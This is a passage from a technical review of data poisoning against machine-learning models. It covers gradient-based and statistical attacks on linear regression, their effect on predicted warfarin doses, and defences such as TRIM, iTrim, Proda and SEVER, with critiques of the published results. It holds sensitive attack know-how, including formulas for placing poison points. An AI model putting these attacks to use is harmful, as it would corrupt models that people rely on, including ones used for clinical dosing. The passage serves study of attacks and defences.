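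| Mean distance | those within a set distance of the opposite class's mean | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The detector based on neighbourhood labels caught nearly all the poison but wrongly flagged 17% of the whole MNIST training set. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with more classes, the other three detectors still found at least 96% of the poison.

The perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose each detector's settings to maximise its accuracy, which requires knowing which points are poison. A real owner would have to guess the distance threshold, and both detectors with perfect scores lose recall when it is too low and precision when it is too high. Two of the detectors also need to know which class the attacker is targeting. The scores measure detection, not how much accuracy a classifier regains after the owner removes the flagged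 points.

The neighbour-distance detector also depends on the poison fraction. By default, it averages a point's distance to the nearest 10% of the data set. When a fifth of the data is poison in one tight cluster, all of a poisoning point's nearest neighbours can be poison too, so the average distance is tiny. At a poison fraction of 3%, at least 70% of those neighbours would be clean, and the signal would be much weaker. The owner could shrink the neighbourhood to match the poison fraction, but wouldn't know that fraction in advance. An attacker could also weaken the signal by deliberately spreading the points out. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave attacks designed to evade their detectors to future work.

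## 2018: attacks on linear regression

An attacker who poisons a regression model can set the response to any value in the permitted range, rather than only flip a label. Jagielski and colleagues therefore treat the response as another coordinate of the poisoning point and use the gradient to update all coordinates together.

"Manipulating Machine Learning" (Jagielski et al., 2018) describes itself as the first work on poisoning linear regression. Mei and Zhu had already flattened a regression line in 2015, but by changing existing response values in one small data set. The 2018 attacks add new points and can target OLS, ridge, LASSO or the elastic net.

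### The joint gradient

Let $N=n+p$ be the number of training points, clean and poisoned together. In the optimality conditions for squared error, the response $y_c$ of the poisoning point appears in only one term of each sum. Differentiating with respect to it gives

$$\Big(G+\tfrac\lambda2v\Big)\frac{\partial w}{\partial y_c}+\mu\frac{\partial b}{\partial y_c}=\frac{x_c}{N},\qquad \mu^\top\frac{\partial w}{\partial y_c}+\frac{\partial b}{\partial y_c}=\frac1N.$$

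Here $G$, $\mu$ and $v$ are the same as in the 2015 feature-selection gradient, and $v$ is zero for OLS as well as for LASSO. The derivatives with respect to the features have the same matrix on the left, so the attacker can solve for everything at once:

$$\begin{bmatrix}G+\frac\lambda2v&\mu\\ \mu^\top&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial w/\partial x_c&\partial w/\partial y_c\\ \partial b/\partial x_c&\partial b/\partial y_c\end{bmatrix}=-\frac1N\begin{bmatrix}x_cw^\top+(f(x_c)-y_c)I&-x_c\\ w^\top&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

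Optimising the response adds one column to the right-hand side and needs no further matrix inversion. The chain rule then gives the slope of the validation MSE with respect to the whole point $z_c=(x_c,y_c)$:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal W}{\partial z_c}=\frac2m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)\Big(x_j^\top\frac{\partial w}{\partial z_c}+\frac{\partial b}{\partial z_c}\Big).$$

Jagielski and colleagues print a version with $2/n$ in front and $\lambda$ where there should be $\lambda/2$. The 2 should cancel, because squared error contributes it on both sides. For OLS and LASSO, the mistake only doubles the length of the gradient, which hardly matters to an attacker who searches for the best step length. For ridge and the elastic net, it also changes the direction slightly, as if the penalty were twice as strong.

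For OLS and ridge, the validation MSE is jointly convex in the responses of all the poisoning points when their features are fixed. An attacker can therefore always maximize it by setting each response to either its minimum or maximum allowed value. The same is not guaranteed for the features.

### A worked example

Take ten clean points on the line $y=x$, with squared inputs that sum to 4, and fit $f(x)=wx$ by least squares without a bias. The clean slope is 1 and the clean MSE is zero. The attacker adds one point $(x_c,y_c)$ with both values between 0 and 1. The new slope is

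$$w=\frac{4+x_cy_c}{4+x_c^2},$$

and the MSE on the clean points is $0.4\,(w-1)^2$.

| Poisoning points | Slope $w$ | MSE on the clean points |
|---|---|---|
| one at $(1,0)$ | 0.800 | 0.016 |
| two at $(1,0)$ | 0.667 | 0.044 |
| one at $(0.5,0)$ | 0.941 | 0.0014 |
| one at $(0.47,1)$ | 1.059 | 0.0014 |
| one at $(0,1)$ | 1.000 | 0 |

Moving the point from the middle of the bottom edge to the corner makes it more than eleven times as harmful. Adding a second point at the same corner nearly triples the damage.

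At $(1,0)$ the derivatives of $w$ are $-0.32$ with respect to $x_c$ and $0.2$ with respect to $y_c$. The MSE changes by $-0.16$ per unit of $w$, so its gradient with respect to $(x_c, y_c)$ is $(0.0512,\,-0.032)$. The attacker would move the point further right and down to increase the MSE, but the box blocks both moves.

The example also shows that an attacker does less damage by keeping the response fixed. Suppose the attacker copies a clean point at $(0.7,0.7)$ and reverses the copy's response to 0.3. Moving only the feature takes the copy to $(1,0.3)$, where the MSE is 0.0078. Moving both coordinates takes it to $(1,0)$ and doubles the damage.

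### Why corners work

OLS leaves residuals on its training data that are uncorrelated with the features. The MSE on the clean training points after poisoning is therefore the clean MSE plus the average squared change in the model's predictions. Jagielski and colleagues prove a version of this, namely that an attacker who maximises either quantity follows the same gradient. With a single poisoning point, the increase has a simple form:

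$$\Delta\mathrm{MSE}=\frac1n\,e^2\,\frac{h}{(1+h)^2},\qquad e=y_c-f_0(x_c),\qquad h=\tilde x_c^\top\big(\tilde X^\top\tilde X\big)^{-1}\tilde x_c.$$

Here $f_0$ is the clean model, $\tilde x_c$ is the feature vector with a 1 appended for the bias, and the rows of $\tilde X$ are the clean points in the same form. The number $e$ is the signed vertical distance from the poisoning point to the clean model. The number $h$ is the point's leverage, which is large when the point lies in a direction where the clean data vary little. In the example, $h=x_c^2/4$. The point $(1,0)$ has $e=-1$ and $h=0.25$, which gives 0.016.

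Both $e^2$ and $h$ are convex functions of the point's coordinates, and a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. A point with high leverage and a response far from the clean prediction is therefore usually in a corner. (The last factor grows with $h$ only up to $h=1$, but that is already a great deal of leverage for one point in a large data set.)

The two aims can conflict. Along the top edge of the example, moving right raises the leverage but brings the point closer to the clean line. The best position on that edge is near $x_c=0.47$, not at a corner. That position is also a local maximum for the joint attack, so an attacker who starts with a response above the line gets stuck there and does less than a tenth of the possible damage. The corner $(0,1)$ is useless, because without a bias term a point at $x=0$ has no leverage.

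*Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* makes the related argument that an attacker who maximises a quadratic finds the best solution on the boundary of the feasible region. The features can still lie inside their own limits, because the training equations also define that region. In the example, the best feature value is 0.47 when the response is fixed at 1.

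### An error in the simplified gradient

To explain how poisoning points move, Jagielski and colleagues also give a shorter gradient for OLS, with the average squared change in predictions as the objective:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal W}{\partial x_c}=\frac2n\big(f(x_c)-f_0(x_c)\big)(w_0-2w),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal W}{\partial y_c}=\frac2n\big(f(x_c)-f_0(x_c)\big),$$

where $w_0$ holds the clean weights. At $(1,0)$ in the example, this gives a slope of 0.024 with respect to $x_c$. The true slope is 0.0512.

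There are two mistakes in the derivation. The first line of the proof in their appendix, once multiplied out, is

$$\frac2n\Big[\big(f(x_c)-y_c\big)(w_0-w)-\big(f(x_c)-f_0(x_c)\big)w\Big].$$

The next line replaces $y_c$ with $f_0(x_c)$, which is valid only if the poison's response equals the clean model's prediction or if $w=w_0$. In the first case, a single poisoning point lies on the clean line and has no effect, so the formula holds only trivially, with both sides equal to zero.

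The proof also uses the clean data's version of $G$ and $\mu$ where the linear system requires the poisoned one. For one poisoning point, correcting this only rescales the result, and the exact gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal W}{\partial x_c}=\frac{2}{n(1+h)}\Big[\big(f(x_c)-y_c\big)(w_0-w)-\big(f(x_c)-f_0(x_c)\big)w\Big],$$
$$\frac{\partial\mathcal W}{\partial y_c}=\frac{2}{n(1+h)}\big(f(x_c)-f_0(x_c)\big).$$

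At $(1,0)$ these give 0.0512 and $-0.032$, as they should. The first term in the brackets moves the point towards higher leverage, and the second moves it to where the model's prediction is further from the response. The derivative with respect to $y_c$ always pushes the response away from the clean model, so Jagielski and colleagues are right about that.

With heavier poisoning, the printed formula can have the wrong sign. If six points are at $(1,0)$, the slope $w$ is 0.4. The MSE rises at a rate of 0.038 as one of them moves outwards, but the printed formula gives $-0.024$, so following it would move the point back in. This should not affect the experiments, because the attack algorithm uses the full linear system. The simplified version serves only as intuition and motivation for a faster attack.

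### Three design choices

The attacker revisits each poisoning point in turn, as in 2015, and stops when a full round changes the objective by less than 0.00001. Jagielski and colleagues vary three things within this scheme.

The first is the starting response. The attacker copies random training records and replaces each response $y$ with either $1-y$ (inverse flipping, or InvFlip) or $1-y$ rounded to 0 or 1 (boundary flipping, or BFlip). InvFlip barely changes responses near the middle of the range. For example, a scaled house price of 0.45 becomes 0.55 under InvFlip but 1 under BFlip. Jagielski and colleagues also tried many ways to choose the starting features, but none was much better than choosing them at random.

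The attacker can optimise the features alone or the features and response together. The objective can be the MSE on a separate validation set or the training objective of Xiao and colleagues, which is the MSE on the clean training points plus the penalty.

These options give eight combinations. The closest equivalent of the 2015 attack combines InvFlip, features alone and the training objective. Jagielski and colleagues use it as their baseline and call it BGD (baseline gradient descent). They use OptP to mean whichever combination did the most damage to a given model and data set, so an OptP result is the best of several, chosen after the fact, like the best-of-five runs in the 2012 digit experiment.

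Boundary flipping and joint optimisation were each part of the best combination in five of the six cases listed for ridge and LASSO. Three of the best combinations used the training objective, and the other three used the validation objective.

### StatP

The statistical attack, StatP, needs no gradient. The attacker estimates the mean and covariance of the training data, draws points from a normal distribution with those values, and rounds every feature to 0 or 1. The attacker then gets the trained model's prediction at each point and sets the response to the end of the range further from that prediction.

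This puts every point in a corner and makes $e$ as large as the range allows, but chooses the corner at random. The attacker does not need to know the training set or the algorithm. However, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, point out that StatP needs access to the trained model, which a real attacker may not have before adding the poison.

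StatP took about a tenth of a second on the house-price data described below, while OptP took 337 seconds for ridge and 408 for LASSO. OptP usually did more damage, but StatP matched it for ridge on two data sets and beat it by 11% for LASSO on the loan data. On a set of PDF files like the one Xiao and colleagues used, StatP beat both gradient attacks by 40% for ridge. Gradient ascent clearly stopped well short of the best attack wherever StatP's random corners beat it.

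### Loans and house prices

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attacks on three public data sets. To use categorical features in a regression, they turned each one into a group of columns, one per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest.

| Data | Response | Records available | Columns after encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | weekly warfarin dose | 5,700 | 167 |
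| Lending Club loans | interest rate | 887,383 | 89 |
| House sales | price | 1,460 | 275 |

They took 1,400 records from each and used a third each for training, validation and testing. That leaves about 467 clean training records, so a poison fraction of 4% means roughly 19 added points and 20% means 117. They chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation and averaged the results over five runs.

The most detailed figures are for LASSO. A dash marks a combination for which they give no result.

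| Start | Optimised | Objective | Loans: MSE at 12%, 16%, 20% | Houses: MSE at 12%, 16%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvFlip (BGD) | features | training | 0.026, 0.027, 0.027 | 0.034, 0.047, 0.054 |
| BFlip | features | training | 0.028, 0.032, 0.033 | 0.080, 0.145, 0.172 |
| InvFlip | both | training | 0.026, 0.027, 0.029 | 0.040, 0.047, 0.052 |
| BFlip | both | training | 0.029, 0.032, 0.032 | 0.080, 0.145, 0.172 |
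| InvFlip | both | validation | – | 0.369, 0.369, 0.369 |
| BFlip | both | validation | 0.030, 0.034, 0.038 | – |

On the house data at 20% poisoning, the strongest attack produced 6.83 times the MSE of BGD, the largest improvement in the study. The text attributes this result to boundary flipping, but the tables list it under InvFlip. Boundary flipping alone accounts for a factor of 3.18. Optimising a response that starts at 0 or 1 makes almost no difference, presumably because the gradient pushes it towards the limit it is already at.

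With the training objective, optimising the response from an InvFlip start also made little difference. Switching to the validation objective then multiplied the MSE by 7.09. With 275 columns and fewer than 500 training houses, the error on the training houses may not predict the error on new ones well. The table omits the result of optimising only the features with the validation objective, so it does not show how much of the increase depends on joint optimisation.

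An MSE of 0.369 is very large for a response between 0 and 1, since always predicting 0.5 would give an MSE of at most 0.25. The MSE is also the same at all three poison fractions, which suggests that the attack had already reached its maximum effect at 12%.

Other results on the house data are less extreme. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* reports attacks on ridge regression trained on 300 houses. A benchmark attack from earlier work raised the test MSE to 0.012 at a poisoning rate of 4% and 0.029 at 20%, and the paper's own stronger attack reached 0.030. These results suggest that the LASSO result of 0.369 is not typical of the data, but they do not contradict it, because the learner and the training set differ.

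The loan data were much harder to poison, and the best attack raised LASSO's MSE to only about 1.4 times that of BGD. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that loan rates do not follow a linear pattern, so the clean records are already spread far from the model and poisoning points stand out less. Another possible explanation comes from the OLS formula above, in which the increase depends on distance and leverage, not on the noise in the clean responses. The loan data have only a third as many columns as the house data, so there are fewer directions in which clean records are scarce.

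*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) keeps the joint gradient but changes the attacker's objective, and reports larger errors than the 2018 attack at the same poisoning rates.

### Large ratios from small errors

In the best case for the attacker, OptP raised the MSE to 155.7 times that of the clean model. A ratio like this depends as much on the clean model as on the attack. For OLS on the clean training data, poisoning adds an amount to the MSE that does not depend on how noisy the clean responses are. The ratio is

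$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{clean}}}=1+\frac{\Delta\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

An attack that adds 0.1 to the MSE multiplies it by 101 if the clean MSE is 0.001, but only by 6 if the clean MSE is 0.02. In the worked example the clean MSE is zero, so even the weak poisoning point at $(0.5,0)$ produces an infinite ratio.

Squaring also exaggerates the change. A 155.7-fold increase in MSE is a 12.5-fold increase in the typical error. If the ratio comes from LASSO on the house data, where the poisoned MSE was 0.369, the clean MSE was about 0.0024. The typical error would then have risen from about 5% of the price range to about 61%, which is still severe damage.

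### Warfarin doses

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose varies widely between patients. Too much causes bleeding, and too little allows clots to form. *Clinical Model for Predicting Warfarin Sensitivity* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes complications from wrong doses as one of the most common reasons for emergency-room visits. According to the review *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*, the algorithms that predict a patient's first dose from genetic and clinical data are linear regression equations.

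Jagielski and colleagues used OptP at a poison fraction of 20%, then compared the doses that the clean and poisoned models predicted for the same patients. Their table gives quantiles of the change as a percentage of the original dose.

| Quantile | Original dose (mg per week) | Change under ridge | Change under LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15.5 | 32% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 21.0 | 88% | 93% |
| 0.50 | 30.0 | 151% | 139% |
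| 0.75 | 41.5 | 274% | 224% |
| 0.90 | 52.5 | 460% | 359% |

Under LASSO, the dose changed by at least 93% for three quarters of patients, at least 139% for half, and at least 359% for a tenth. The paper's summary gives 139% as the average change for half of the patients. This understates the result, because 139% is the smallest change in that half. At a poison fraction of 8%, the dose still changed by at least 75% for half of the patients.

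The quantiles are computed separately for each column, so the patients in the last row are not necessarily those with the highest original doses. Large percentage changes are more likely at low original doses, because the same change in milligrams is a larger share of a smaller dose. If the poisoned model adds 40 mg to everyone's weekly dose, the increase is 258% for a patient on 15.5 mg and 76% for a patient on 52.5 mg.

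The table measures changes in predictions, not harm to patients. A doctor would probably question a prescription for four times the usual dose. A later experiment by Müller and colleagues is more informative about smaller errors, which are harder to notice. They added only 2% poison to the warfarin data, about the average share supplied by each of the data set's 59 contributors. They counted a predicted dose as acceptable if it was within 20% of the patient's true therapeutic dose. Across seven types of model, the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose fell by a median of 21%. LASSO's mean absolute error rose from 8.49 to 11.20.

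Their attack, called Flip, changes only the responses and uses no gradient. The attacker takes records from a substitute data set, picks those whose responses are closest to one end of the permitted range, and moves each response to the other end. This makes $e$ large but leaves the record's leverage unchanged. On average over 26 data sets, 4% of such points roughly doubled the MSE of most models. Much of the damage in regression therefore comes from the response alone, and an attacker can cause it without the training set or any knowledge of the model.

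### Transfer to substitute data

Jagielski and colleagues also tested an attacker with limited knowledge, who has only a substitute training set. The table shows the resulting MSE divided by the MSE of the attack with perfect knowledge.

| Data | Attack | LASSO | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | OptP | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Health care | StatP | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loans | OptP | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Loans | StatP | 1.11 | 0.99 |
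| Houses | OptP | 1.78 | 0.48 |
| Houses | StatP | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The attacks were only slightly less effective without the real data, except against ridge regression on the house data, where the damage fell by half. StatP's effect stayed within about 11% of its original value throughout, as we would expect, since the method uses only a mean and a covariance.

In five of the six OptP cases, the points computed on substitute data did more damage than those computed on the real training set. Demontis and colleagues sometimes saw the same thing with classifiers, and the likely cause is again that the direct attack stopped at a poor local maximum. Five runs may also be too few to average out random differences between data splits. Chance seems to have played a large part in the house results, since they were 1.78 for one learner and 0.48 for the other.

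### Linear models and distant points

Corner points are effective against linear models because a linear model can fit them only by changing its slope, which changes its predictions everywhere. Müller and colleagues found that StatP is almost harmless to nonlinear models. With 10% poison, a neural network's MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Genuine records rarely have features in the corners of the box, so a flexible model can fit the isolated clusters of poison there without changing its predictions for real data.

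The same isolation could make the poisoning points detectable. Jagielski and colleagues describe them as inliers because StatP draws them from a distribution with the mean and covariance of the clean data. But the attacker then rounds every feature to an extreme and sets the response to the end of its range furthest from the prediction. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that a defence which rejects extreme values can detect such points. Extreme values stand out less in encoded categories, because those columns contain only zeros and ones in genuine records too. But StatP as described rounds each column separately, so it could produce a record that assigns a house to two neighbourhoods or to none.

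## 2018 to 2026: defences for regression and attacks that resemble clean data

Poisoning points in the corners of the permitted range look like outliers, and since the 1960s statisticians have had methods for fitting data that contain outliers. Jagielski and colleagues tried three older defences against OptP, the strongest gradient attack in their 2018 tests. None worked reliably, and two made the model worse.

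### Huber, RANSAC and RONI

Huber regression limits how much a large error counts. With $r$ for the residual, the gap between predicted and true response, it replaces the squared error with

$$H(r)=\begin{cases} r^2 & \text{if } |r|\le\delta,\\ 2\delta|r|-\delta^2 & \text{if } |r|>\delta.\end{cases}$$

RANSAC (random sample consensus) fits a model to a small random sample and counts how many points lie far from it. If too many do, it tries another sample. RONI (reject on negative impact), which Nelson and colleagues had tried on spam filters in 2008, drops a point if training on it worsens results on a validation sample.

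The figures for ridge regression on the house-price data show how badly this went.

| Defence | MSE as a multiple of the clean model's |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| Huber | about 198 |
| RONI | 71.1 |
| RANSAC | 4.7 |

Jagielski and colleagues used the best of five settings for both Huber and RANSAC, so poor tuning does not explain the result. They think these methods failed because the poisoning points were too similar to the clean data to be singled out. More specific reasons may lie in how each method works.

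In least squares, each training point contributes to the gradient in proportion to its residual times its feature vector. Huber regression caps the residual at $\delta$ but does not limit the features, so a point with high leverage can still make a large contribution. It also caps the contribution of clean records, which have large residuals once the poison has moved the model. This may be why Huber regression did worse than plain ridge. Results for Müller and colleagues' Flip attack, which changes only responses, fit this explanation. With 2% poison in the warfarin data, Huber regression's mean absolute error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, while ridge's rose from 8.49 to 10.99.

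RANSAC needs at least one sample without poison. If $q$ is the poison fraction, the chance that a random sample of $k$ points is clean is about $(1-q)^k$. The house data have 275 columns, so a fit without a penalty needs 276 points. At 20% poison, the chance that all 276 are clean is about $2\times10^{-27}$. A sample of 25, the smallest size in the test, is clean about once in 265 draws, but 25 records are too few to determine 275 weights.

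RONI judges points one at a time, so it relies on each poisoning point doing noticeable damage by itself. A single email that contains the whole dictionary can do that to a spam filter, but one poisoning point among a hundred similar ones hardly changes a regression model. The validation sample also had only 50 records, some of which could be poisoned.

A fourth method, which Chen, Caramanis and Mannor published in 2013, comes with a proof of robustness, but its MSE was up to 63,087 times that of the undefended model. The proof assumes features that are uncorrelated, equally scaled and no heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, and the house, loan and warfarin data do not meet these conditions.

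### How TRIM works

Jagielski and colleagues proposed their own defence, TRIM, which looks for a set of training points that a single model fits well. It assumes that the training set has $n$ clean points and $p$ poisoning points, and that the owner knows $p$.

1. Pick $n$ of the $n+p$ points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the squared error of every training point under this model.
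3. Keep the $n$ points with the smallest errors and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the kept points stops falling.

A point dropped in one round can return in the next. The procedure may keep some poisoning points permanently, but only if they lie close to the final model. Jagielski and colleagues argue that such points do little harm.

TRIM always stops, because neither choosing the points with the smallest errors nor refitting the model can raise the loss, and the loss cannot keep falling forever when there are finitely many subsets of size $n$. In practice, it took a few dozen rounds at most. It averaged 0.02 seconds on the house data, compared with 7.9 seconds for Huber regression and 15.7 seconds for RONI.

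For both ridge and LASSO, TRIM's MSE was at most 1% higher than the clean model's on all three data sets. For LASSO on the house data it was 6.4% lower, presumably because TRIM also removed some unusual but genuine houses.

### The guarantee and its limits

TRIM comes with a theorem about the best possible subset. Let $\alpha=p/n$ be the number of poisoning points per clean point, with $\alpha<1$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model with the lowest training loss over all choices of $n$ points, and let $\theta^\star$ be the model trained on the clean data. Then there is a set $\mathcal D'$ of $(1-\alpha)n$ clean points with

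$$\mathrm{MSE}(\mathcal D',\hat\theta)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathcal L(\mathcal D_{\mathrm{tr}},\theta^\star).$$

The proof is short. The $n$ clean points are themselves one of the candidate subsets, so the best subset $\mathcal I$ has a loss of at most $\mathcal L(\mathcal D_{\mathrm{tr}},\theta^\star)$. At most $\alpha n$ of its points are poison, which leaves at least $(1-\alpha)n$ clean ones. Squared errors are never negative, so leaving out the poison can only lower their sum:

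$$(1-\alpha)n\,\mathrm{MSE}(\mathcal D',\hat\theta)\ \le\ n\,\mathrm{MSE}(\mathcal I,\hat\theta)\ \le\ n\,\mathcal L(\mathcal D_{\mathrm{tr}},\theta^\star).$$

Dividing by $(1-\alpha)n$ gives the result. It needs no assumption about the data or the attack.

Jagielski and colleagues state that the factor is at most 1.25 when $\alpha$ is at most 0.2. Their experiments use poison fractions of up to 20%, which corresponds to $\alpha=0.25$ and a factor of 1.33.

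A larger gap is that the theorem covers only a subset $\mathcal D'$ of the clean points. Jagielski and colleagues argue that if $\alpha$ is small, the error on $\mathcal D'$ must be close to the error on all the clean data. That would be reasonable if $\mathcal D'$ were a random subset, but TRIM leaves out the clean points that fit worst.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Fitting $f(x)=wx$ to ten clean points, eight at $(0,0)$ and the others at $(1,\,0.9)$ and $(1,\,1.1)$, gives a slope of 1 and an MSE of 0.002. The attacker adds two points at $(1,0)$, a poison fraction of 17%. TRIM's best subset consists of the eight points at the origin and both poisoning points, which a slope of 0 fits perfectly. The theorem holds because the error on the eight clean points in that subset is zero. But over all ten clean points the MSE is 0.202, nearly four times the 0.052 that the owner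 would get without a defence.

The theorem also concerns the global optimum, whereas TRIM's alternating steps find only a local one. Suppose the attacker instead places the two points at $(1,\,0.2)$ and $(1,\,-0.2)$. The best subset is now the clean data, which gives the correct slope of 1, but TRIM reaches that slope from only about one random start in seven. For example, if the first random subset includes all four points at $x=1$, the slope starts at 0.5. TRIM then keeps the points with responses 0.9 and 0.2, moves the slope to 0.55 and stops.

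These failures depend on just two clean points determining the slope. On the real data sets, OptP's points had large enough errors for TRIM to remove them. However, OptP was designed to damage an undefended model and did nothing to keep those errors small.

### Guessing the poison fraction

When Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM, they gave it the exact number of points to remove. Müller and colleagues objected in 2020 that no owner has this information.

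Müller and colleagues used Flip to poison the warfarin, loan and house data at a rate of 4%, then ran TRIM with guesses of that rate from 0 to 10%. The test error was lowest when the guess was right. TRIM left poison in the data when the guess was too low and discarded genuine records when it was too high. The discarded genuine records were those that fitted worst, so the model lost information about unusual cases.

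Iterative TRIM, or iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses of how much of the data is poisoned and tracks the training loss. While poison remains, each increase removes points with very large errors, so the loss falls steeply. Once the poison is gone, the loss levels off. iTrim stops at the first guess where the loss changes by less than a threshold. The threshold was set at 0.001 for responses scaled to between 0 and 1, but values from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well.

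They tested both defences against Flip on 26 data sets with seven types of model, at poison fractions of up to 10%. Without a defence, the average MSE started at about 0.003 for most models and rose steadily with the poison fraction. The exceptions were Huber regression and support vector regression, whose losses grow only linearly for large errors. They gave TRIM a fixed guess of 14% for the poison fraction, to imitate a cautious owner. iTrim, with 14% as its upper limit, did better, especially when the true fraction was low.

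iTrim removed nearly all the damage from 2% poison on the warfarin data. The median error across the seven models was 8.49 without poison, 11.07 with poison and 8.51 after iTrim. The median loss of acceptable dose predictions fell from 21% to zero.

iTrim depends on a visible bend in the training loss. Flip produces one because it moves responses from one end of the range to the other. If the poisoning points had errors similar to those of clean records, the loss would fall smoothly, and iTrim would have no clear place to stop. Nobody seems to have tested it against such an attack.

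### A different attack objective, and Proda

Wen, Zhao and colleagues address both attack and defence in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*. Their attack, Nopt, is designed to scatter the training data as much as possible by maximising the model's loss on the whole poisoned training set, including the poisoning points. At a poison fraction of 20%, LASSO's MSE under Nopt was 0.10 on the house data and 0.094 on the loan data, compared with 0.085 and 0.062 under their version of the 2018 attack.

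The comparison is less favourable to Nopt than it looks. The errors appear to include those on the poisoning points, which Nopt is designed to increase but which do not affect real predictions. The version of the rival attack used in the comparison was also weaker on the house data than the original, with which Jagielski and colleagues had reached 0.369.

Their defence, Proda, resembles RANSAC. It draws many random groups of $k$ points and fits a model to each. For each model it takes the $n$ closest training points, refits, and computes the MSE on those points. It then returns the set with the lowest MSE. The number of groups $M$ has to be large enough that at least one is almost certainly free of poison:

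$$\big(1-(1-q)^k\big)^M\le 10^{-5}.$$

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* describes Proda's running time as logarithmic and TRIM's as exponential in the worst case. Proda's running time is logarithmic in the permitted probability of failure, but it grows exponentially with the group size $k$, which must exceed the number of features.

| Features | Group size $k$ | Groups needed at 20% poison |
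|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 38 |
| 5 | 50 | about 807,000 |
| 275 | 276 | about $6\times10^{27}$ |

The defence experiments used only the first three to eight features of each data set, which the paper attributes to computational limitations. By the paper's estimates, TRIM took 0.021 seconds on average, and Proda took 0.037 seconds with groups of six and 807 seconds with groups of 50. TRIM's exponential worst case is an upper bound on the number of subsets it could visit, and the paper gives no example of a data set on which TRIM comes close to that bound.

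Proda tolerates a rough guess of the poison fraction, as long as the guess is not too low. For LASSO on the house data, with groups of 70 and a true poison fraction of 20%, the MSE was 0.005 when the owner assumed 20%. When the owner assumed 10%, it was 0.075, more than twice the clean value of 0.03.

These figures do not measure how well the defended model predicts new data. On a set of bicycle-rental records, the MSE after Proda was about $10^{-19}$, compared with 0.015 for the clean model. An error that small is possible only on points that lie almost exactly on a plane. The MSE was probably calculated on only the points that Proda kept, and a defence can always lower that error by discarding points the model fits badly.

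### SEVER and provable guarantees

TRIM, iTrim and Proda all treat a small residual as a sign of a clean point. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look instead at how each point pulls on the model. Their defence, SEVER, trains the model as usual and computes the gradient $g_i$ of each training point's loss with respect to the weights. It finds the direction $v$ in which these gradients vary most and gives each point the score

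$$\tau_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)^\top v\big)^2,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. It removes the points with the highest scores, retrains and repeats.

For squared error, $g_i$ is proportional to the residual times the feature vector, so a point with a modest residual can still score highly if its leverage is high. The optimality conditions also explain why poison should stand out. Without a penalty, the gradients of all training points sum to zero at the trained model. The poisoning points must therefore balance the clean ones, and

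$$\text{average poison gradient}=-\frac{1-q}{q}\times\text{average clean gradient}.$$

At a poison fraction of 5%, the average poison gradient is 19 times as large as the average clean one. The ratio falls to 4 at 20% and 1.5 at 40%, so a method that relies on this contrast has a weaker signal as the poison fraction grows.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on ridge regression, using a drug discovery data set with 3,084 training examples and 410 features. They placed the poisoning points to cancel the correlation between features and responses, which pushes every weight towards zero, and tuned them so that ordinary filters would miss them. With one added point for every ten clean ones (a poison fraction of 9%), SEVER had a test MSE of 1.42, compared with 1.23 for the clean model and between 1.51 and 2.33 for the other methods.

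The other methods included RANSAC and filters that removed points with large losses, large gradients or unusual features. Most did worse than removing no points. The poisoning points had losses well within the normal range, so the filters mainly discarded genuine data, which increased the poison's share of what remained. When Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the attack against SEVER instead, SEVER's error remained fairly small.

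SEVER is also guaranteed, with a probability of at least 90%, to return a model at which the gradient of the true expected loss is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt q$, plus the training algorithm's own error. The number of features does not appear in this bound. The guarantee requires that the clean gradients have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, for all permitted weights, and that their average is close to its true expected value.

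For linear regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to show that the distance between the estimated and true weights is at most of order $\sqrt q$ if the following conditions hold.

- The responses follow a linear model plus noise that is independent of the features, with mean zero and variance 1.
- The features have a variance of at most 1 in every direction and bounded fourth moments, which rules out very heavy tails.
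- The number of examples is of order $d^5/q^2$, where $d$ is the number of features.

With the 275 columns of the house data and 20% poison, $d^5/q^2$ is about $4\times10^{13}$. The constant factor is unknown, but a training set of a few hundred houses is clearly far too small for the theorem to apply. SEVER may still work on such data, as it did in the drug experiment, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

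Other provable methods need conditions at least as strong. Several assume that the attacker corrupts only the responses, which excludes every attack that moves features to a corner. One allows corrupted features but assumes that the clean features are normally distributed, and it relies on an optimisation method too slow for large data sets. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) proved a result for data whose underlying features vary in only a few directions. TRIM's theorem avoids such assumptions but guarantees much less.

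### Attacks that stay close to the clean data

Until 2026, most attacks on regression simply maximised the error. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that a real attacker would also want to avoid detection, since an owner who notices the poison may throw away the whole training set. For a similar reason, Frederickson and colleagues added a detection penalty to the LASSO attack in 2018.

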